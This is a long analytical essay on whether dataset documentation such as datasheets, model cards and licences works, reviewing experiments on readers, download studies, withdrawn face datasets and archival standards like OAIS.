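Gebru and colleagues opposed automating documentation because they wanted dataset makers to reflect, whereas Heger's participants wanted as much automation as possible. Heger and colleagues, two of whom helped invent datasheets, mostly agree with Gebru and colleagues but accept automation for simple tasks, such as extracting metadata or warning that a document needs an update.

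As a compromise, a model could draft the documentation and the maker could check it. A small experiment by Arda and colleagues bears on how well this would work. They worried that their "correct" answers might favour Sonnet 4.5, which had drafted them, so they had volunteers repeat the checking for ten papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Scored against the new answers, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.824 to 0.634.

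The volunteers had the papers in front of them both times, but what they accepted as correct depended heavily on which draft they were given. They weren't necessarily careless, since a field can have several acceptable answers. Still, the result suggests that a maker who checks a plausible draft will mostly keep it. Makers know more about their data than these volunteers did and might catch more errors. But they are also busy, and people who answer "yes" to get through a form will probably approve a fluent paragraph just as quickly.

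The case for automation is that datasets often have no documentation without it. More than two-thirds of the datasets on Hugging Face had none in March 2023, and automation doesn't stop makers from reflecting on their data if they weren't going to write anything anyway. Documentation that people write also goes out of date, while a program can update the number of rows every night. One of Heger's participants said they wouldn't have much confidence in a datasheet from two years ago.

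Writing documentation by hand doesn't guarantee reflection either. Some of Heger's participants said the questions made them think, even about other datasets, but the five who saw no unsuitable uses for their data had read the same questions.

Drafts written by a model are most dangerous in the fields for limitations and unsuitable uses. Readers can see from a blank field that nobody has considered the matter. If a model fills it with general remarks about possible bias, readers can no longer see this, and the dataset's maker has no reminder to answer.

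Software could instead draft only what it can find and turn the rest into questions. Several of Heger's participants asked for something similar, a form that changes according to earlier answers. In the example of the invented ward, the software could fill in the number of rows and the unit, flag 99 as an impossible temperature, and prompt the nurse to explain what it means. It could also ask how staff had chosen the patients, and leave that field blank until somebody answered.

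## Do people who are given documentation notice more or choose differently?

Documentation helps only if readers use it. Suppose a researcher downloads the invented ward's temperature data, along with a note that staff measured only patients with suspected fever. The researcher might not open the note, or might read it without realising that the data can't show the average temperature of all patients on the ward. A researcher who does realise this can look for another dataset, or keep this one and draw conclusions only about patients with suspected fever.

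Studies can measure at least four outcomes: whether people read the documentation, notice a problem, choose a different dataset or model, and use the data better. None of these guarantees the next. People can read all the documentation and miss a problem, or notice it and keep the same dataset or model because they have a deadline.

### An experiment with a datasheet

Careful people may both read more documentation and make fewer mistakes, so comparing readers with non-readers can't show what effect the documentation had. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the documentation.

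Only one randomised experiment seems to have tested this with a datasheet. It comes from Boyd's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), and appeared as an article in 2021. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and had an average of 3.5 years' experience.

Boyd told participants that a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They received 171 photographs of faces and had about 25 minutes to work out whether and how to use them. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, which meant that a program trained on them would probably work less well for women and people who aren't white.

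Eleven of the 23, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. The datasheet didn't describe this possible lack of consent as an ethical problem. Boyd had planted other problems that it left out, such as the privacy of the shops' customers.

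The engineers said their thoughts aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The main result is when each engineer first raised an ethical issue:

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
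| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The first outcome was whether the engineers read the datasheet, and ten of the 11 read at least part of it without encouragement. Boyd had worried that they wouldn't, and had planned to rebalance the groups if too few did. Three complained about its length and looked at something else first, but came back to it when they had questions about the data. The one engineer who never read it was also the only person in the study who never raised an issue.

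People at work may be less diligent than Boyd's volunteers, who had very little else to look at and knew a researcher was recording their screens.

### Could the difference be chance?

Sixty-four percent of the engineers with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of the others. The difference is big, but the groups were so small that it could easily have arisen by chance.

If the datasheet had no effect, the same 11 people would have spoken up whichever group they were in. If Boyd had repeatedly assigned the 23 engineers to the two groups at random, at least seven of those 11 would have landed in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Adding the equally unlikely results in the other direction brings the figure to 22%. This is a two-sided Fisher test, and researchers usually want a result below 5% before they rule out chance.

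A result of 22% doesn't show that the datasheet was useless either. If datasheets did raise the share of engineers who speak up from 33% to 64%, an experiment would need nearly 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the usual test for statistical significance. Boyd had about a quarter of that number in each group.

The recordings give some further reason to think that the datasheet helped. Of the seven engineers who had a datasheet and raised an issue, four raised their first one while reading it. The other three were looking at the photographs or the task description, as were all four who raised an issue in the other group. So the photographs and task description prompted about the same share of people in both groups, and the datasheet prompted the other four. But those four might have noticed something a few minutes later without it.

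Boyd also points out that speaking up is an imperfect sign of noticing. The engineers without a datasheet may have seen the same problems and thought them irrelevant to the task. If so, the datasheet was still useful because it showed engineers that such problems were part of the job.

### What the engineers did with the datasheet

One engineer at first dismissed much of the datasheet, saying "I don't think I care" on reaching the section about restrictions. After reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

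Technical passages, such as the description of how the makers had selected the photographs, also prompted engineers to raise issues. They accounted for three of the six times the datasheet did so. This fits Bender and Friedman's argument for data statements, that a plain description of a dataset can reveal its biases even if it includes no questions about ethics.

Another engineer found it somewhat reassuring that a datasheet existed, because it suggested that people had already discussed the concerns. They still read it critically, and wanted to know why the makers had deleted some photographs and how they had checked that every photograph contained a face. If a program had done the checking, the dataset might contain only faces that were easy for a program to find, which is a problem with Labeled Faces in the Wild.

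The datasheet also helped with ordinary engineering. One participant learned from it that the faces were all centred in the pictures, and realised that a program for security cameras would have to handle faces anywhere in the frame.

There is a little evidence on the third outcome, choosing differently. Four engineers considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. By the same test, a split of four to none would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But this was one of many comparisons Boyd could have made. The figure also rises to about 15% if we count an engineer without a datasheet who considered stopping the whole project, which would also have meant not using the photographs.

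Engineers who noticed the imbalance disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from every group. One engineer without a datasheet looked for a way to darken the skin of people in the existing pictures. Another, who had a datasheet, considered the same idea but dropped it because facial features differ too.

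### What a face dataset can't test

Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. Race and policing were in the news, and bias in face recognition was already well known. Engineers could see the problem without a datasheet, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. A warning about something nobody could guess, such as the extra care that pneumonia patients with asthma received, might make more difference to readers. It might also be easier to miss, because readers wouldn't be looking for it.

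Another limit is that Boyd judged who had raised an issue partly from screen recordings, which showed who had a datasheet. The study also used only one task. Nobody built the software, so the study provides no evidence on the fourth outcome, whether a datasheet leads to a better product.

Asking people about problems may be an easier way to get them to notice some. When Boyd asked the engineers in the interviews about ethical or legal issues, all but one could name an issue or had already mentioned one. Boyd suggests that companies could ask such questions from time to time, since a question on every form might soon get an automatic "no". But a question can only bring out what people already know or suspect, so an analyst could not have learned from one that 99 meant "no reading" on the hospital ward.

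### Adding cards to 42 models

Boyd watched people work, whereas Liang and colleagues, who also counted the model cards on Hugging Face, tested whether improving a model's card changes its downloads. This test comes closest to measuring the third outcome, choosing, because people who download a model have at least decided to try it.

Researchers took 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

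Downloads also change for reasons unrelated to cards, so the researchers tracked 92 similar models that didn't get a new card and used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly downloads rise from 1,000 to 1,200 for models with new cards, and from 1,000 to 1,100 for the comparison models. The first group grew by 20%, but it would probably have grown by 10% anyway, so the estimated effect of the cards is 10 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the cards, both groups would have changed by the same percentage.

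In the first batch, of 26 models, the cards had no visible effect. Downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (margin of error 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models over the holiday. This isn't very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The holiday would also have reduced downloads of the comparison models, and the method is supposed to remove changes that both groups share.

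A more likely explanation is that the batches were too small. Among 16 models, one whose downloads tripled would raise the average by 12.5 percentage points. The average rise over all 42 models is about 12%, almost all of it from the second batch. Liang and colleagues sampled the comparison models at random, but they don't say that they randomly chose which models got cards, and they call for larger randomised studies.

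### Why downloads don't measure good use

Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people were choosing better. A card with a clear example of how to run a model may attract people who would otherwise have given up. They may use the model well, or copy the example without reading the section on limitations.

A good warning can also lower the number of downloads. If the ward's documentation said that the temperatures were unsuitable for comparing hospitals, people who wanted to compare hospitals would not download the file. The documentation would have helped them, so the drop in downloads would not mean it had failed.

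Download counts can miss useful work done with a dataset. Hemphill, Pienta and colleagues (2022), in *How do properties of data, their curation, and their funding relate to reuse?*, studied 380 datasets from ICPSR, the social-science archive in Michigan. People can analyse some of these on the archive's website without downloading them. Those datasets had 25% fewer downloads than otherwise similar ones, presumably because some users didn't need the file.

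Downloads can also overstate use. One person may download the same file several times, a program may download it automatically, and many people never open what they download. Hemphill and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting separate users. Citation counts can understate use, because researchers often use data without citing them properly, and teachers who use them in class may publish nothing. An earlier study of the same archive found that some of its ten most downloaded datasets ranked much lower by citations.

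### Does documentation make data popular?

Yang and colleagues found that popular datasets on Hugging Face usually have more complete cards, but that doesn't show that the cards attract users. The popularity may come first, or a well-known laboratory may produce both good cards and popular datasets because it has staff to write the cards and a reputation that attracts users.

Yang and colleagues also examined "Usage" sections, which give instructions for downloading and using the data. A third of the cards had one. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. Deleting the Usage section from a card lowered the model's predicted downloads by 1.85% on average.

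They describe this as an experiment on the section's influence, but nobody removed a section from a real card and observed what users did. The model had learned which words appear on the cards of popular datasets, so it would also predict fewer downloads if someone deleted the name of a famous university, even if that name had never affected anyone's decision to download.

Hemphill and colleagues had better information, because ICPSR records what its staff do to each dataset. Staff curate the data, which means cleaning and describing it, at one of three levels of effort. Datasets with the most curation had more users, as did datasets to which staff had added the wording of the survey questions or more subject terms. This held after the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of variables and how long the data had been available.

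These figures are also hard to interpret as effects of documentation. Staff decide how much to curate a dataset partly by how much interest they expect, so a dataset may get more curation because people were already going to want it. Datasets in collections with outside funding had more than twice as many users as the others, and such funding often pays for publicity as well.

Curation also involves more than documentation. *A dataset for measuring the impact of research data and their curation* describes ICPSR staff checking for missing values, labeling variables and creating a codebook. In the ward's file, a curator might replace the 99 with a blank, and users would calculate the right mean without reading any documentation. According to *Understanding the value of curation*, which covers US data repositories, it is still unclear which parts of curation add the most value.

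The result for subject terms is fairly easy to explain. Hemphill and colleagues report that users search the archive by keyword or phrase more than two-thirds of the time, so a dataset with more terms turns up in more searches. That would be a benefit of documentation, but it helps people find data, not necessarily understand it.

### What medical experts say they would do

When Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed 21 experts for their medical version of the datasheet, all of them said they would use such documents if datasets came with them. This is weak evidence that they would read them. The interviewers had designed the document and had sent it to the experts at least three days before the interviews. It was also easy for the experts to say yes, because someone else would have to write the documents.

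The interviews are more useful as a guide to what readers want to know. Machine-learning researchers mostly asked what was in a dataset and how its versions differed. Clinicians cared more about which hospitals the patients came from, how staff had calibrated the instruments, and who had been left out. One expert said they knew what it meant for X-rays to come from a particular unit for newborns, "but most people don't".

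Another, describing how they would choose a dataset, said that one whose photographs were all taken from the same angle with the same camera would be fine for a program that would always receive such pictures, but "terrible" for one that consumers would use with their own phones. They also accepted that a dataset needn't represent everyone, as long as users know this from the start.

A datasheet should make this reasoning possible, but the expert could explain it without one. Experts like these may benefit most from a datasheet because they know which answers to look for. They may also have less need of it than other readers, if they would have asked the makers anyway. An interview can't show which of these is true.

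### Using documented numbers correctly

A study of Wikipedia data comes closest to measuring the fourth outcome, whether people use data better. The foundation that runs Wikipedia publishes how many times people in each country view each page per day. To protect readers' privacy, it releases two versions of the dataset with slightly altered counts. One version rounds each count up to the next hundred, and the other adds a random positive or negative amount. The second method is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much the published figures can reveal about any one person.

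For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation for both versions, improved it with advice from five experts, and gave it to 15 experienced data users. The documentation explained how far a published count might be from the true count. For the version with random noise, the true count would be within 35.7 views of the published count 95% of the time.

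The first task was to find the most viewed page on a certain day and give the margin of error for its count. Fourteen of the 15 readers did this correctly. The study had no group without documentation, so it can't show exactly how much the documentation helped. But readers could hardly have worked out the margin of 35.7 from the published counts, so they almost certainly got it from the document.

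The second task was to average a page's views over ten days and give the margin for the average. With random noise, some days' counts are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out and the margin shrinks by a factor of the square root of ten, from 35.7 to about 11.3. Rounding up never makes a count too low, so those errors can't cancel. The average may be up to 99 views too high, just as each day's count may be.

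Only three of the 15 got this right, and two of those three had recently taken or taught a statistics class. Several others thought the errors would add up over the ten days, and one compared them to interest building in a savings account. All 15 had read the same accurate document, but it gave the margin for a single count, and they needed to know how margins combine.

The document could have included that too, at least for averages. Triedman and colleagues would like software to do such calculations automatically. That seems better, because users will always want some calculation the document doesn't cover.

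The study also has some evidence on how people choose data. At first, participants found the rounded version easier to understand. As they read and worked through the tasks, they grew more comfortable with the random noise and less comfortable with the rounding. One, who had just tried the version with noise, rejected the rounded data for a particular use because of how it had been processed. This participant called it "wholly unsuitable" for studying rarely viewed pages, because rounding would hide the difference between one view and 50.

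Others had the same facts, found the version with noise more useful, and wrongly suspected that it must therefore protect privacy less. One method can be both more accurate and more private than another.

### When true details raise trust too much

Documentation could also do harm if readers take its length as a sign of quality. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested something similar in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. "Trust junk" is information that makes a model seem more trustworthy without helping anyone judge it.

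The researchers built a deliberately terrible model to predict who would pass the American bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates passed, it was still right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The researchers recruited people online and randomly divided them into three groups, with 83 people in the final sample. Everyone saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and was told that computer scientists had developed the model. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw those statistics, charts of each candidate's scores, and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

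People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong, and they trusted it significantly more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or sex in the predictions. Fewer did in the groups given more to read. Nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

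The groups differed on how fairly they thought the model treated people of different races. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated it 3.9 and the other two rated it 4.8. Their answers didn't differ significantly when the researchers asked whether the model was biased in general or treated men and women differently.

The experiment tested explanations of a model's predictions on members of the public. It didn't test datasheets or the engineers who might read them. The researchers also chose details that would distract people, whereas datasheet writers usually try to inform them.

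But ordinary documentation can contain the same sort of details without anyone intending to mislead. Model cards tend to give one overall evaluation score, and a card for the bar-exam model could truthfully report 93.7%. Separate results for Black men would have revealed the flaw immediately, because the model predicted that all of them would fail.

A datasheet could likewise be accurate about funding, file formats and licences but omit who is missing from the data. Boyd's experiment can't show how readers would react to that, because its datasheet stated that the source was mostly male and white. To find out, an experimenter would need to give a third group a datasheet that is equally long and accurate but omits this fact.

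## Do users respect the limits that documentation states?

Boyd's engineers had about 25 minutes with their photographs, so the experiment couldn't show what people do with a dataset over the following years. Published papers and code provide a partial record, which researchers have used to check whether people stop using a dataset after its makers withdraw it and whether they follow terms such as "non-commercial research only".

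Some of the people on record as breaking a limit knew about it and ignored it, while others never saw it. Most were working from copies that no longer had the original documentation.

### Two withdrawn datasets

In 2016 researchers released DukeMTMC, a set of videos filmed on Duke University's campus, to test programs that track people from one camera to the next. The same year, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of "celebrities" for face recognition. Critics later pointed out that many of the celebrities were fairly ordinary people, that the people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data. The makers took both datasets offline in April 2019.

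To find out what happened next, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), listed the papers that cited either dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or a popular dataset derived from one of the three. The lists contained more than 10,000 entries, so they took a sample of 946 papers, and Peng went through it to see which data each paper had really used. For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample was a fifth of the list. It contained these uses in papers published in 2020:

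| What the researchers used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaled up, that is roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in one year. The true numbers are probably higher, because nobody has a complete list of derived datasets.

Some of these researchers did nothing wrong, since a paper from early 2020 may describe work finished before the withdrawal. The sample can't separate those papers from ones whose authors looked for a copy afterwards. But Peng and colleagues found two Reddit posts whose writers mentioned the privacy investigations and still asked where to get the data. Another writer, a student, was "stuck" because the papers on their thesis topic relied on DukeMTMC.

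DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were withdrawn without a request to stop using the data, and the official copies of both licences disappeared with the websites. One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university ethics board's guidelines by filming outdoors and sharing the videos without protections, but a researcher looking for the dataset would probably not have seen the apology. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over".

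### Why a later count was lower

In *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) found only four machine-learning systems on GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M on 10 December 2022. Because Peng and colleagues had found 21 projects, they concluded that the number of systems using withdrawn datasets was falling.

I don't think the two counts can show a fall, because the teams searched for different things.

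Peng and colleagues started with six kinds of face-recognition model from papers, followed the papers' links to code, and searched GitHub for each model's name. Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset's name, first on GitHub, where they found only tools for cleaning datasets, and then on Google. A page that offers a model called ArcFace and gives its training data as "ms1m" could easily turn up in Peng's search but not in Chen's.

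Rechecking the original 21 pages would be a better test. Peng and colleagues checked them in 2021 and found that 20 still offered the model.

Chen and colleagues also examined popular GitHub projects that work with images. Of the 116 that named their datasets, six (about 5%) used a withdrawn one, but another 147 didn't name their data.

### How copies lose their documentation

Suppose someone downloads the invented ward's temperatures, deletes the 99, and publishes the other three readings as "Clean Hospital Temperatures". Someone else merges that file with forty others into a "World Body Temperature Collection". The note that staff measured only patients with suspected fever is in a separate document, and neither of them copies it. A third person who trains a model on the collection has no reason to think the note exists. Even if the ward then withdraws its file, the collection stays online.

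People published cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M under names such as "ms1m-ibug" and "ms1m-arcface", and one GitHub user asked whether these were the same as "ms1m-v1" and "ms1m-v2". Seven papers in the sample used "a cleaned version" without identifying it. Of 142 papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images derived from DukeMTMC, 29 cited only the original dataset. A reader who followed that citation would find documentation for different data.

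Filtering a dataset can also make its original documentation wrong for the filtered copy. Five of the datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M leave out many photographs to remove errors. If this cleaning removed more pictures of one group than another, an accurate description of who was in the original would not fit the copy.

Merging datasets makes it harder to trace where their text came from. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 44 popular collections of text for training language models and found 1,858 separate datasets inside them. The makers of such collections often just cite the papers behind the datasets they include, so volunteers had to go through about 500 papers to find out where the text originally came from.

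The limits on MS-Celeb-1M were lost more often in models trained on it than in datasets derived from it. Both withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, were for non-commercial use only. Peng and colleagues found that all four available datasets derived from DukeMTMC kept this term, as did four of seven derived from MS-Celeb-1M. But only three of the 21 GitHub pages with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M kept it. Nine had a licence that allows commercial use, and the other nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues count all 18 as commercially licensed, but that number is too high, because publishing a model without a licence doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

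The law is unclear on whether a dataset's terms also bind people who use a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions of this question. One person wrote that nearly everyone assumes the terms don't, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of Keras and PyTorch, two popular tools for building models, thought such use was generally allowed but wouldn't give an official answer.

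In 2019, twelve years after releasing Labeled Faces in the Wild, its makers added a disclaimer about commercial algorithms. Peng and colleagues found four companies advertising their scores on the dataset despite the disclaimer, one of them an accuracy of 99.88%. The companies weren't breaking a licence, because the dataset never had one. Commercial testing was also normal by the time the disclaimer appeared, with commercial systems producing 41 of the 49 results added to the dataset's website after 2016.

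### Missing and wrong licences

Mahari and colleagues looked up the licence that each dataset's makers had chosen and compared it with what three sites displayed. The sites showed no licence for between 69% and 72% of the datasets. After a manual search, the researchers still had no licence for about 30%, so in many cases a licence existed but was missing from the page where people find the data.

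They also report that Hugging Face showed terms that were too permissive for 27% of the datasets, GitHub for 29%, and Papers with Code, a site that links papers to their data, for 16%. These figures include restricted datasets shown with no licence, which a cautious user would treat differently from datasets shown with the wrong one. Of 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 217 without a licence, 122 with a licence that allowed commercial use, and only 93, about a fifth, with a restriction.

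Contributors often caused the errors by mistaking the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. Some of the 432 restrictions are debatable. Mahari and colleagues counted text generated by OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Those terms may not bind someone who got the text from a third party.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces permissive licences from datasets to models to the applications that use them. These licences, such as MIT, allow almost any use as long as people pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the datasets labelled with such a licence, 96.5% didn't include its text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, 27.59% kept the notice. Only 5.75% of applications that used a properly documented model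 kept its notice. Passing on a notice takes a minute and costs nothing, so these low figures suggest that most people never think about it.

Restrictions in a dataset's licence also rarely carry through to the applications built from it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. "Share-alike" licences require people to release adapted versions on the same terms. Among chains with a known licence at every step, 15,678 began with a share-alike dataset, and 739 of them (4.7%) ended with an application under a share-alike licence. Every other type of licence with such obligations survived in less than 7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences.

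The contrast arises partly because permissive licences are so common. If most programmers put an MIT licence on everything, a permissively licensed dataset will usually lead to a permissively licensed application even if nobody checked. A changed licence isn't always a breach, because an application's licence may cover only the programmer's own code, while the model remains under its own terms. The study also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It does show that a user can't learn a dataset's limits from the application's licence.

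A wrong licence can be expensive. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence although the copyright owners had granted no rights. A Danish rights group forced the collection's withdrawal in 2023. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

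### Remedies and the evidence for them

None of these studies gave some datasets a remedy and compared them with others that went without, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Peng and colleagues recommend that makers of riskier datasets require people to apply for access, with each request decided individually. The makers would then at least have a list of people to contact if they withdrew the dataset. But an approved user can still pass on a copy. MS-Celeb-1M's licence prohibited redistribution, yet people could still download the dataset from Academic Torrents and Archive.org two years after Microsoft removed it.

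Makers can also choose a licence that forbids particular uses, such as surveillance. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found licences of this kind on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, and their clauses varied. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has one. Jewitt and colleagues found that 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder didn't pass on its restrictions. Users of those applications would have had no warning against surveillance, though this doesn't mean anyone used them for it.

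Clearer wording might help. DukeMTMC's licence explicitly required derived datasets to carry the same terms, and all four derived datasets did, though four is too few to prove much. Peng and colleagues advise dataset makers to state whether their terms also cover models trained on the data, which would at least make their intent clear.

A withdrawal notice should tell people to stop using the data and why. The makers of Tiny Images, which was withdrawn over offensive labels and lack of consent, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Chen and colleagues found two systems still using Tiny Images, four using MS-Celeb-1M, and two using DukeMTMC. These numbers are too small to show whether the request worked, and the datasets may not have been equally popular to begin with.

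Researchers continue to cite scientific papers after journals retract them, perhaps because many copies don't mention the retraction. Peng and colleagues therefore want conferences to require authors to check whether their datasets have been withdrawn. If a dataset's creators no longer maintain it, someone else has to announce the withdrawal. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish lists of datasets that people should no longer use for testing.

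A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, is a permanent code that leads to a dataset's page even if the files move. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had one. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that a repository maintain a lasting page for each DOI. With such a page, someone looking for DukeMTMC would have found its licence and the reason for its withdrawal instead of an error message. The page helps users of a copy only if the copy's documentation gives the original's identifier. NeurIPS now requires authors to name the datasets from which theirs is derived, which should make this more common, at least for new datasets.

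All these remedies need someone to carry them out for years, and the researchers who made a dataset may change jobs or lose interest. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* suggests giving the work to a proposed American facility that would supply academics with data and computing power. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* doubts that such stewards would get enough funding or recognition, because academics get credit mainly for publishing new results. Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues much the same about creating datasets. ICPSR, the social-science archive, shows that an organisation can look after data for decades, but Hemphill and colleagues measured how many people used its datasets, not whether they kept to the terms.

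### Can outsiders still examine withdrawn data?

Restricting access can also protect makers from criticism. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, object to "inaccessible or disappearing datasets" because people need to study the data that shaped systems in everyday use. Bandy and Vincent could examine BookCorpus only because of a security flaw. Researchers also need old data to repeat an experiment or compare a new program with earlier ones on the same test.

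One reply is that a dataset can be withdrawn without being deleted. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes a withdrawal framework that would preserve limited access to datasets for research, legal or historical purposes. Under such a framework, Bandy and Vincent could have applied for access to BookCorpus, but a company that wanted to train a new model on it would have been refused.

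Some scrutiny doesn't require the data. Peng and colleagues learned how people used DukeMTMC from papers, licences and code. But nobody could have found the offensive labels in Tiny Images without access to the dataset. When critics need access, it matters who decides on their applications, because a dataset's makers have a reason to turn them down. An independent archive would have less reason to refuse, though it would still have to weigh each request against the privacy of people who never agreed to be in the dataset.

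## Can a document hold all the context an outsider needs?

Even when a dataset's documentation is accurate and stays with every copy, a reader who takes it seriously may not learn everything they need. The makers may never have written some of it down, and some of it may matter only for a use nobody had thought of. There is also a more general argument that no document can ever be complete.

### The regress argument

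Data need context, so their makers write documentation. But readers also need context to understand the documentation. If the makers supply that context in a second document, readers need context for that one too, and so on forever.

The staff of the invented ward might write a note saying that they took temperatures only from patients with suspected fever. If a reader asked what made them suspect fever, the staff could add that the patients felt hot or had rigors. A reader who didn't know the word "rigors" would have to look it up in a medical dictionary, which explains it using other words.

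Koesten, Simperl and colleagues (2018) note in *Everything you always wanted to know about a dataset* that readers construct the meaning of a short written dataset summary themselves, and that cultural differences can lead them to misread it.

The regress stops as soon as it reaches words the reader already understands, and for a nurse it probably stops at the first note. The regress argument is right about a reader who knows nothing at all, who couldn't use the dictionary either, but people who download hospital data know more than that. Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point about explanations in general in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he argued that an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, but not every misunderstanding we can imagine.

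So no document is complete for every reader, but one may be complete enough for a particular reader. Its writer therefore has to decide who that reader is.

### How archives stop the regress

Archivists have made this decision part of an international standard, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which is a model for organisations that preserve information over the long term. It comes from the CCSDS, an international committee on space data, but many other kinds of archives now use it.

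CCSDS's *Recommended Practice for an OAIS Reference Model* (2012) defines an archive's "designated community" as the group of potential users who should be able to understand its information. Their "knowledge base" is what they already know. The archive has to work out what that includes and keep whatever else they need to understand the data.

*Defining the Designated Community* (Keitel and Mitcham, 2023) gives the example of an archive for geography researchers, which needn't explain mapping software because the researchers already know how to use it. The DCC, a British centre for data curation, quotes the standard's own example of a reader who doesn't know English. To serve this reader, an archive would have to keep an English dictionary and grammar with its English texts, in a form the reader could understand.

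CCSDS also sets a test for whether the archive has kept enough. Information is "independently understandable" if the community can use it without resources that aren't widely available, "including named individuals". The documentation fails this test if a nurse in the designated community has to phone the ward to ask about the 99.

The current edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (March 2025), adds "preservation objectives" so that archives can apply this test more consistently. For the ward, one objective might be that a nurse with only the file and its notes can calculate the correct mean of the three real readings.

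Many archives haven't yet defined a community. Keitel and Mitcham report that in a quick poll at a 2022 event on the subject, the vast majority of attendees had no definition. In *Designated Community*, Frank and Rothfritz (2022) interviewed people involved in certifying archives and found them uncertain how to apply the concept, although it is a foundation of the certification.

### A reader outside the community

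NASA's Space Science Data Coordinated Archive has clearly defined its community. According to the statement that Keitel and Mitcham quote, it generally designs its documentation for scientists with a relevant college-level education or equivalent experience. It distributes data to the general public but doesn't count them as part of that community, and its staff are generally not available to help people without the right background. A school class could therefore download the data, fail to understand the documentation, and have nobody at the archive to ask.

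Unlike the class, which would know it was confused, an outsider may not notice that something is missing. Suppose the ward's archive serves only nurses from the same hospital, who all know that staff take temperatures when they suspect a fever. The OAIS rule lets the archive leave this out because its community already knows it. A statistician from elsewhere would find the unit and the meaning of 99 in documentation that meets the standard, but not the reason staff took the temperatures, and might well report 38.2 °C as the average for the whole ward.

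Kilbride (2018), writing for the Digital Preservation Coalition, accepts that archives need some limit on what they document, because without one they would face the "recursive absurdity" of documenting all human knowledge. But he objects that OAIS gives archives no explicit duty to help people outside their community, or even to listen to them. He thinks this is understandable for a specialist archive, such as one that serves professional archaeologists, but more worrying for public records.

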